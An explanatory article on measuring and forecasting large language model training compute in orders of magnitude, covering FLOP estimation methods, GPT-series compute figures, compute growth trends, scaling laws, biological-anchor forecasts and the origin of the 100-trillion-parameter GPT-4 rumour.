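# Forecasting the next large language model in orders of magnitude of training compute

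## What an order of magnitude of training compute means

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write prose or produce computer code. Training one takes a very large amount of arithmetic, called training compute, which has grown so quickly that people who follow the field count it in factors of ten, or orders of magnitude. A forecaster may write that the next model in OpenAI's GPT series will need "two orders of magnitude" more compute than the last, meaning a hundred times as much, and then use that figure to guess how much more able the model will be. The guess is only as reliable as the two compute totals behind the ratio, and for several of the best-known models one of those totals is an estimate.

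### Operations, parameters and tokens

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers, the format computers use to store fractions and decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP spent on its final training run. By convention, this excludes earlier experiments and abandoned runs. FLOP/s, which many writers confusingly spell FLOPS, measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips in operations per second. Older papers also use the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The usual shorthand for a number such as 3 × 10^23 is 3e23.

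Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the units of text that the model reads and predicts, often words or parts of words. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of data. Post-training is everything after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The GPT series has had this split since the first GPT, which OpenAI described in 2018 as a system that learned from a large amount of unlabelled text and was then fine-tuned, or briefly trained again, on much smaller datasets for specific tasks.

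Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), and raising that probability to one half would reduce the loss to 0.69.

### From ratios to sums

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a ratio r equals log10(r) orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase is 2 orders of magnitude, and a threefold increase is 0.48. Half an order of magnitude is therefore about 3x, not 5x.

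The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, since log10(a × b) = log10(a) + log10(b). If one model uses 100 times the compute of its predecessor and the next uses 30 times as much as that, the overall increase is 3,000x, or 2 + 1.48 = 3.48 orders of magnitude. Compute that grows by a factor g each year grows by g^t in t years, which is t × log10(g) orders of magnitude. At 5x a year, compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, so a hundredfold increase takes 2 ÷ 0.70, or just under three years.

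Actual growth has been close to that rate. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, fitted a straight line on a log scale to 428 notable models of all kinds published since 2010. The heading on its page gives growth of 4.4x a year, while the results table gives 4.7x, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.3x to 5.2x. In orders of magnitude, the interval runs from 0.63 to 0.72 a year. The difference between the two ends is negligible for a forecast one model ahead, but over ten years it grows to about 0.8 of an order of magnitude, or nearly a factor of seven.

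### Counting the operations

There are two direct ways to estimate a model's training compute. One of them starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When the model processes a token (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this backward pass involves two calculations for each layer, one for the layer's own parameters and one for the signal passed back to the previous layer, and that each takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds 4 operations per parameter, for a total of 6 per token.

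*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, includes this calculation in an appendix. Multiplying 6 by 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens gives 3.14e23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's researchers left out the attention operation, in which the model relates tokens to one another, because it typically used less than 10% of the total compute in the models they were analysing. An omission of that size lowers the estimate by about 0.04 of an order of magnitude.

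The formula multiplies parameters by tokens, so size alone is a poor guide to compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists two DeepMind models: Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 325 billion training tokens, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, but its training compute was 5.63e23 FLOP, nearly the same as Gopher's 5.46e23.

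Parameter counts are even more misleading for mixture-of-experts models. These models divide parts of the network into many blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters in the other experts aren't used for that token, so the formula should include only the active ones. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the total is 1.3e24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1e25 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of 31, or 1.5 orders of magnitude.

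Post-training compute has to be estimated separately. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, left fine-tuning out of its compute figures because it was hard to estimate and was only a small fraction of pretraining. Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token than pretraining does. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter to generate each token and 6 to learn from it, for a total of 8, plus another 2 if a second copy of the model checks the output as a reference. Whether one can still ignore post-training depends on how many such tokens a developer uses, which outsiders often do not know.

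### Counting chips and days

The other direct method starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, a chip Nvidia released in 2022, could perform 1e20 operations a second if every chip ran at an assumed peak of 1e15 FLOP/s. No cluster reaches its peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful training arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4e19 operations a second, which over a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) comes to about 3.5e26 FLOP.

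Outsiders usually have to guess utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its database, puts the typical range for large training runs at 30 to 50%, a spread of 0.22 orders of magnitude. Some runs fall below that range, and Epoch AI's collection of published figures includes a rate of 25% for GPT-3. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever a developer has published enough detail.

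The peak speed is a less obvious source of error, because it depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips handle shorter, less precise numbers much faster. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives the H100's speeds as up to 67 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The last two figures assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Training can make almost no use of sparsity, and without it both speeds fall by roughly half, which gives the round figure of 1e15 operations a second for 16-bit training. An estimator who copies the 16-bit speed from the specification sheet without halving it overstates the compute by a factor of two. One who assumes 16-bit numbers for a run that used 32-bit ones overstates it about fifteenfold.

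Developers often do not report the numeric format they used for training. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) could identify it for only 272 of 837 notable models, and many of the rest were high-profile recent releases. By then 16-bit formats had become standard and 8-bit training was just emerging. Epoch AI does not adjust its compute totals for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training could therefore record up to twice the FLOP from the same chips in the same time, but the model would not necessarily learn twice as much.

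Where a developer publishes both sets of inputs, analysts can check one method against the other. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, Epoch AI multiplied 1,720,320 hours of chip time by a peak of 312 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 40%, and got 7.7e23 FLOP. It also counted operations from the model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, and got 8.4e23 FLOP. The difference is 9%, or 0.04 of an order of magnitude. If a developer discloses neither set of inputs, analysts infer compute from the model's test scores, which is much less direct.

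### The GPT series from 2018 to 2023

Epoch AI lists totals for all the main GPT models up to GPT-4. The steps between them follow by division.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of previous model | Step in orders of magnitude | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8e19 | – | – | Outside estimate; OpenAI's own total is higher |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9e21 | 106x | 2.02 | Outside estimate |
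| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | 163x | 2.21 | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 2.6e24 | 8.4x | 0.92 | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 8.1x | 0.91 | Outside estimate from second-hand reports |

The two smaller steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 add up to 1.83 orders of magnitude, so each whole-number generation took roughly two orders of magnitude more compute than the one before. This is why people commonly assume that a new GPT number means about 100 times more training compute.

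The pace was far less regular than the size of the steps. Training compute grew by 4.2 orders of magnitude in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3, then by 1.8 in the almost three years from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The later rate is about 4.5x a year, close to the trend for notable models in general. The fast early growth was possible because GPT-1 was small even for its time. OpenAI trained it on a single machine with eight chips, and by Epoch AI's figures, Google's 2016 translation system had used over 300 times as much compute.

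Only the GPT-3 total in the table comes from a full calculation that the developer published. For GPT-1, OpenAI published a hardware estimate based on 8 chips running for 30 days at 33% of a peak of 12 trillion operations a second. The total was 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or 8.3e19 FLOP, which is 4.6 times the figure in the table. Using OpenAI's number reduces the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 from 2.02 orders of magnitude to 1.36, so the first "hundredfold" increase may have been only about 23-fold.

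Estimates of GPT-2's training compute vary because outsiders have had to reconstruct how much text the model processed. Construction Physics uses 2.3e21 FLOP, only 0.08 of an order of magnitude above Epoch AI's 1.9e21. *Inverse Scaling* uses 28 billion tokens, a guess at the size of the training corpus, which with 1.5 billion parameters gives 2.5e20 FLOP. The most likely reason this result is so low is that the model was trained on its corpus several times, and the formula needs the tokens from every pass.

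An error of a factor of two hardly matters on this scale. Suppose GPT-2 took 3.8e21 FLOP, twice the figure in the table. The step up from GPT-1 would rise by 0.3 orders of magnitude, to 2.32, and the step to GPT-3 would fall by the same amount, to 1.91. Both would still round to two, and the distance from GPT-1 to GPT-3 would not change.

GPT-4 is the shakiest entry, and unfortunately it is also the baseline for most later forecasts. Epoch AI built its estimate on second-hand reports that allowed a rough reconstruction of the hardware and the length of the run. It marks such differences in quality with three labels, each of which stands for a 90% confidence interval:

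- **Confident:** within a factor of 3 either way, about 0.5 of an order of magnitude. Directly reported figures belong here, as do estimates in which only the utilisation had to be assumed.
- **Likely:** within a factor of 10, or one order of magnitude. The inputs are more ambiguous, for instance when a paper names the chip and the training time but not the number format.
- **Speculative:** within a factor of 31, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. The estimate relies almost entirely on plausible ranges for facts that the developer never reported.

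Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative record. The label allows anything from 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP, which would put the step from GPT-3 between 0.3 and 3.3 orders of magnitude, but that range is probably too wide. The label describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more accurate than it suggests. Epoch AI also classes the same figure as "Low-precision" in a separate list of models above 1e25 FLOP, where "Speculative" is reserved for models about which even less is known. A comparison between two models still inherits the errors of both. If each total is accurate to within half an order of magnitude and the errors are independent, the step between them is accurate only to within about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

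## The first compute trends and the projections beyond GPT-3 (2018 to 2020)

A forecaster who has a baseline also needs a growth rate to project the next model's compute and a rule for predicting the model's ability from that compute. Researchers published the first widely used versions of both between 2018 and 2020.

### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) charts the estimated training compute of fifteen AI systems from 2012 to 2017. The chart starts with AlexNet, an image classifier that trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, and ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs. The others include the image classifiers VGG and ResNet, an Atari-playing program, the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, Google's translation system and a bot for the video game Dota 2. OpenAI chose systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their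 time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. The chart includes no GPT model because GPT-1 appeared a month after it was published.

The line of best fit for training compute doubled every 3.4 months, which is 2^(12/3.4), or 11.5x, a year (1.06 orders of magnitude). Compute increased more than 300,000x from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, whereas doubling every two years (a common form of Moore's law) would have produced a 7x increase. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves OpenAI's earlier wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and used an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law, which would have produced a 12x increase.

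OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers running more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the projects used one to eight graphics chips. Between 2014 and 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit the growth, but the largest runs still used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI thought that being confident the trend would stop in the short term would be a mistake.

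Carey (2018) replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing so fast would soon become unaffordable, and the arithmetic supports him. If a dollar buys ten times more compute every five years, which is at the fast end of the historical range, spending must grow by about 7x a year to keep compute growing at 11.5x a year. At that pace, spending on a machine would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in just over six years.

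The trend broke much sooner than that. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was more than two and a half years older. By Lyzhov's estimate, an experiment on OpenAI's trend line in early 2021 would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

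That conclusion depended partly on a disputed estimate of the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. An earlier calculation had assumed 600 agents training for 14 days each and reached 2.4e24 FLOP, which would have roughly continued the trend. Lyzhov instead counted 12 agents training for 44 days and got 2e23. A reader then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with circuit boards, and correcting this lowered the estimate to 6e22. The highest and lowest estimates differ by 1.6 orders of magnitude.

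OpenAI's chart also ended at an unusual moment, because AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero had recently become the first models above 1e23 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found that they used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. Most of that compute went into simulating games to generate training data. No language model reached a similar scale until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020.

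### Other models, other slopes

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. For the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. When they extended the same fit to February 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred to explain the difference from OpenAI's trend by splitting the data. In their account, a small group of very large models appeared in late 2015, using two to three orders of magnitude more compute than the rest, and then grew more slowly. OpenAI had fitted one line through both groups, which made the jump between them look like steady growth. This is plausible, but Sevilla and colleagues chose the large models by eye before setting the statistical threshold, and they said they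 were not confident in the distinction.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates, up to May 2024. It defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. The table lists the main fits in common units.

| Source | Models | Period | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
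|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 selected systems | 2012–2017 | 3.4 | 11.5x | 1.06 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All, AlexNet to AlphaZero | 2012–2017 | 3.7 | 9.5x | 0.98 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All | 2012–2022 | 5.7 | 4.3x | 0.63 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale only | 2015–2022 | 9.9 | 2.3x | 0.36 |
| Epoch AI | Notable | 2010–2024 | 5.9 | 4.1x | 0.61 |
| Epoch AI | Frontier | 2010–2024 | 5.0 | 5.3x | 0.72 |
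| Epoch AI | Frontier, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018–2024 | 5.8 | 4.2x | 0.62 |
| Epoch AI | Frontier, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018–2024 | 7.0 | 3.3x | 0.52 |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 3.7 | 9.5x | 0.98 |

Including two AlphaGo systems lowers the recent frontier growth rate from 4.2x to 3.3x a year, because they raise the starting point. Training compute for language models grew by 9.5x a year because these models began far below the frontier and caught up with it around mid-2020, when GPT-3 came out. Growth among the ten largest then slowed to about 5x a year. Epoch AI summarizes the overall trend as 4x to 5x a year. Fits that begin after the AlphaGo period are steadier. In Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition*, the results barely change when the start year moves between 2017 and 2019, or when the analysis covers the top 5 or 15 models instead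 of the top 10.

Nobody has established why growth in training compute slowed at the frontier. Sevilla and colleagues suggested several possible explanations, namely the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of engineering very large clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies never disclosed. Epoch AI suggested that early deep learning had used far less hardware than was available, so researchers could increase compute quickly until training runs passed about 1e22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

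Even over a single GPT generation, the projection depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. GPT-3 used 3.1e23 FLOP, and GPT-4 came out 2.8 years later. OpenAI's 2018 rate projects 2.9e26 FLOP for GPT-4's release date, about 14 times Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 for the model. The large-scale rate from Sevilla and colleagues projects 3.3e24, about a sixth of the estimate. Epoch AI's rate of 4x to 5x a year gives 1e25 to 3e25, but the data behind that range included GPT-4. A fairer test uses only models released up to June 2020, for which Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x a year among notable models and 6.9x at the frontier. Those rates project 8e24 and 7e25, which differ by nearly an order of magnitude and fall on either side of the GPT-4 estimate.

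### Kaplan's power law

A growth rate predicts the size of the next training run but not its result. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied a formula for one result, the loss. They trained transformers, the type of network behind the GPT series, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary) on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or compute, provided the other two weren't holding the model back. For compute they found

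L = (C_c / C)^0.050, with C_c ≈ 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days

where L is the loss and C is the training compute, assuming a model of the best size for the budget, enough data and small batches. The constant C_c depends on the vocabulary and the way text is split into tokens, so it has no deeper meaning. The exponent is the important number.

For a training run of 1 petaflop/s-day, the formula gives a loss of (3.1 × 10^8)^0.050, or 2.66. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, which gives 2.37. Another factor of ten gives 2.11. Each order of magnitude therefore lowers the loss by 11%, whatever the starting compute. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, which is about a million times, or six orders of magnitude.

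An 11% reduction in loss, from 2.66 to 2.37, means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises by about a third, from 7.0% to 9.4%.

The formula can't hold forever. Loss would approach zero as compute grew, but language is partly unpredictable, so no model can predict text perfectly. Later work usually adds a minimum loss that scaling can't get below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form as L = L_∞ + A × C^−α, where L_∞ is that minimum, and treats it as a local empirical model, because different experiments produce different slopes.

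Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their compute formula would fail. They found that ten times more compute was best spent on a model about five times larger, trained on only about twice as much data. With data growing that slowly, their formula for the effect of data allowed loss to fall only as C^−0.03, while their compute formula predicted a faster fall, as C^−0.050. The two predictions contradict each other beyond about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6e23 FLOP, though the team thought this figure could be wrong by an order of magnitude either way. They described the crossing point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3's training compute came within a factor of three of it four months later. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 revised the advice on data, and its loss curve has a floor and a steeper exponent. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) puts that exponent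 at 0.155 to 0.178, against 0.057 for Kaplan's fit at a fixed batch size.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) warned that a smooth loss curve might hide qualitative changes in what a model can do, just as steady economic growth does not show which technologies produced it.

### GPT-3 as a test

GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and used 2.21 orders of magnitude more training compute. Kaplan's formula predicts a 22% lower loss from that increase in compute. OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes for the GPT-3 paper and found that loss kept falling along a power law, with an exponent of 0.048 instead of Kaplan's 0.050. The trend held for about two more orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations.

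GPT-3's size also fitted Kaplan's equations, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI had used Kaplan's results to plan the model, as *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) acknowledges. That estimate puts GPT-3's compute budget into the equations and gets an ideal size of 127 billion parameters, compared with the actual 175 billion.

The loss formula did not predict which tasks a model with lower loss could do. A user could give GPT-3 a few worked examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and the model would often continue the pattern correctly for a new word, without any change to its parameters. Larger models benefited more from such examples, and on some tasks the improvement was abrupt. The 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit addition right only about half the time, while the full model got every problem right. The full model used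 about 13 times as much compute, and Kaplan's formula predicts that such an increase lowers the loss by only about 12%.

Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that readers first dismissed the GPT-3 paper as a colossal waste of compute for moderate gains on benchmarks. Half a year later, after people had seen samples from the model, researchers were claiming that the result had been obvious all along. Both reactions had some basis, because the average benchmark gain was moderate and the learning from prompts was new at that level.

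### Finnveden's extrapolation from loss to benchmark scores

The eight GPT-3 models gave forecasters scores on ordinary benchmarks at different scales, which Kaplan's work lacked. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) used these scores to estimate how much more compute it would take to approach the maximum score on the same benchmarks.

He first put the benchmarks on a common scale, with 0 for random guessing and 1 for the maximum score. For instance, guessing scores 25% on a test with four choices per question, so a model that scores 70% gets (70 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 0.6. He then plotted these values against each model's loss, extended the trend to lower losses, and used scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to reach those losses.

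Projecting scores from compute by way of the loss avoids a bias in the GPT-3 data. OpenAI trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones under Kaplan's rules. The small models therefore scored worse than they could have for their compute, so a line drawn directly from compute to scores would be too steep.

Most of the benchmarks improved smoothly and at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and a reading test whose designers had picked questions that language models got wrong. GPT-3 was in line with the trend from the smaller models. Finnveden concluded that near-maximum scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, or about 3e26 FLOP. He judged that simple scaling would more likely than not reach them after five or six orders of magnitude, or 3e28 to 3e29 FLOP. For the tasks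 most like next-word prediction, he thought about 1e27 FLOP might be enough to match paid crowd workers.

These figures depend on two uncertain assumptions. The first is which of Kaplan's conflicting trends to follow beyond the crossing point. Reducing the loss by 10% takes 0.9 orders of magnitude of compute with an exponent of 0.050 but 1.5 with an exponent of 0.03, and the difference grows over a long extrapolation. The second is the shape of the curve from loss to scores. Scores have a maximum, so Finnveden had to assume how they level off, and a model's early progress above random guessing gives little information about how quickly it will approach that maximum.

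Finnveden updated the graphs with Google's much larger PaLM model in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022). By then Chinchilla had changed the relation between compute and loss. One commenter overlaid the old and new curves and estimated by eye that 1e25 FLOP now reached the loss that would have taken 1e27 under Kaplan's scaling laws. If that is right, better use of data cut the forecast compute by two orders of magnitude. The conversion is rough because Chinchilla's curve levels off at a loss of 1.69 while Kaplan's has no floor, so the same loss need not mean the same thing in both.

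GPT-4 used about 1.8 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, well short of Finnveden's minimum of three. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage, it scored 95.3%, against 79.3% for GPT-3 and about 95.6% for people. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, the score rose from 77.7% to 87.5%, still below the human score of 94%. So Finnveden was too cautious about at least one benchmark in terms of raw FLOP, although GPT-4 also benefited from better training methods, which his main projection left out. The basic approach has lasted. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) found a fairly smooth S-shaped relation between compute and overall scores.

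### Cotra's biological anchors

Finnveden's projection stops at the maximum score on existing tests. In the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020), who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No such AI existed to extrapolate from, so she used quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors, and gave each a probability of being the right guide.

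| Anchor | Basis of the compute estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-like model; each training example takes seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same, with examples of minutes to days | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | The same, with examples of weeks to years | 15% |
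| Genome | Model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. If a brain performs the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP a second, then a billion seconds, or about 32 years, comes to 1e24 FLOP. Cotra adjusted this upwards, since machines learn less efficiently than children. The evolution anchor comes to about 1e41. These two figures are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and most of the probability lies between them, on the neural network anchors, where

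training compute = FLOP per second of thought × seconds per example × number of examples

Scaling laws give the number of training examples, which rises with the number of parameters. With round inputs of about the right size, a model that uses 1e16 FLOP per second of thought and needs 1e15 examples takes 1e31 FLOP to train if each example lasts one second. If each example lasts a day, because the model gets feedback only after a full day's work, the total is about 1e36 FLOP. The length of an example, called the horizon length, matters more than any detail of the brain estimate, and in 2020 there was hardly any evidence about it.

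To convert FLOP into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the economy. She took the probability of transformative AI by a given year to be the probability that its training run would be affordable by then. The median was around 2050.

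The most fundamental objection was that the anchors are irrelevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that brains and evolution use computation so differently from engineered systems that their totals are almost no guide to how much a machine needs. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, had called the method the most informative forecast he knew of in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he replied to sceptics that he agreed with most of their specific criticisms but found the method useful for setting limits. With the evolution anchor, for example, if repeating all of evolution's computation would be enough to produce intelligence, the requirement is at most about 1e41 FLOP, however inefficient that route is. Yudkowsky's objection weakens such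 a limit less than it weakens a median date.

David Roodman, an economist who reviewed Cotra's draft in April 2020, mainly criticized it for keeping so many frameworks. A comment on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* raised the related question of how to combine them. If two estimates of the same quantity have independent, normally distributed errors, Bayesian reasoning averages them, gives more weight to the more precise one, and produces a narrower distribution than either. Two estimates of 1e30 and 1e36, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, would combine to 1e33 with a standard deviation of 1.4. Cotra's weighted mixture keeps both peaks and has a standard deviation of 3.6. Her method is the better fit here because the anchors are competing theories and at most one of them can be right. However, the resulting distribution is so wide that its median depends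 largely on the weights, which are personal judgements.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs*, which relies heavily on Cotra's work, reaches a compatible answer. It assumes budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion and compute per dollar that rises from 1e17 FLOP in 2020 to between 1e19 and 1e23 over the following decades, which allows runs of 1e28 to 1e34 FLOP. It also assumes that one second of brain activity requires 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP, and concludes that a model with 2e12 to 2e16 parameters should be able to match whatever a person does in a second. The ranges for available and required compute overlap enough for human-level ability to look feasible within 20 to 50 years, even without algorithmic progress. A note from mid-2022 describes the estimate as out of date, partly because of Chinchilla.

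The lowest figure, the unadjusted lifetime total of 1e24 FLOP, proved too low. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP, more than ten times as much, and did not transform the world. But Cotra had given that anchor little weight, and other evidence has since pushed forecasts earlier. In 2022 she moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and the importance of scale, but judges that a timeline centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

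Her forecast of training compute held up well. A $1 billion budget in 2025, with four times as much compute per dollar as in 2020, would buy 4e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released that year, was trained with about 5e26 FLOP. If the retrospective is right that her dates were decades too late, her main error was probably in estimating how much compute transformative AI requires, or how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount.

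## From counting parameters to counting compute before GPT-4 (2021 to early 2023)

Finnveden and Cotra made their forecasts in FLOP, but in 2021 most people still described a language model by its parameter count. GPT-3 was known for its 175 billion parameters, and speculation about its successor centred on how many it would have. The most widely shared guess was 100 trillion, which was probably too high by a factor of more than 50. By the time that guess reached its largest audience, DeepMind had also shown that a parameter count is a poor guide to how much training a model has had.

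### Why developers quoted parameters

Developers used to announce their models' parameter counts, but calculating training compute also requires the number of training tokens. For a few years, comparing models by parameters alone introduced little error, because if two models train on the same number of tokens, their compute differs by the same ratio as their parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) listed five of the largest dense models of the time (a dense model uses all its parameters for every token). Four of the five had trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Their developers had copied GPT-3's training setup and followed Kaplan's advice to spend most additional compute on a larger model.

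The table compares those four with Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's team built to test different advice. The compute ratios come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, with rounded token counts.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Parameters relative to GPT-3 | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 | 300 | 1.0x | 1.0x |
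| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.6x | 1.6x |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 3.0x | 2.7x |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 0.4x | 1.9x |

For the first four models, using parameters as a stand-in for compute gives an error of at most 0.05 orders of magnitude. For Chinchilla, the error is 0.67. Chinchilla has fewer parameters than GPT-3, so this method would put its training compute lower, when it was actually nearly twice as high.

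### The claim of 100 trillion parameters

In August 2021 Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, announced that a cluster of its machines could support models with up to 120 trillion parameters. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told VentureBeat (2021) that models had become 1,000 times larger in two years and needed more than 1,000 times as much compute. Cerebras called the system "brain-scale", and Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With Cerebras CS-2* compared the 120-trillion-parameter limit with the human brain's 100 trillion synapses, or connections between nerve cells.

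The same month, Wired published an interview in which Feldman said, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would not be ready for several years. Alberto Romero quotes both remarks in his Algorithmic Bridge essay *GPT-4* and blames himself for spreading the claim. Feldman's statement was weak evidence from the start because he was passing on a private conversation, he was selling hardware for models of that size, and the figure matched the usual round number for the brain's synapses.

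In September 2021, Romero published an article headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters", adding that this was 500 times the size of GPT-3. About 100,000 people read it. He later noticed that he had dropped Feldman's "about" and shortened "several years" to "a few years". He also came to think that Feldman might have meant a later model than the one OpenAI called GPT-4. A thread titled *Rumor* on OpenAI's forum repeated both the 500x figure and the "few years", and one participant concluded that, if it was all true, superhuman intelligence could arrive within that time.

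The picture that made the claim famous, a small circle for GPT-3 next to an enormous one for GPT-4, had a separate origin. In March 2023, the podcaster Lex Fridman told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the image came from a talk Fridman had given around the time of GPT-3's release. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Fridman had been comparing language models with the number of synapses in the brain, and said he should have written "GPT-N", for some future model, instead of GPT-4.

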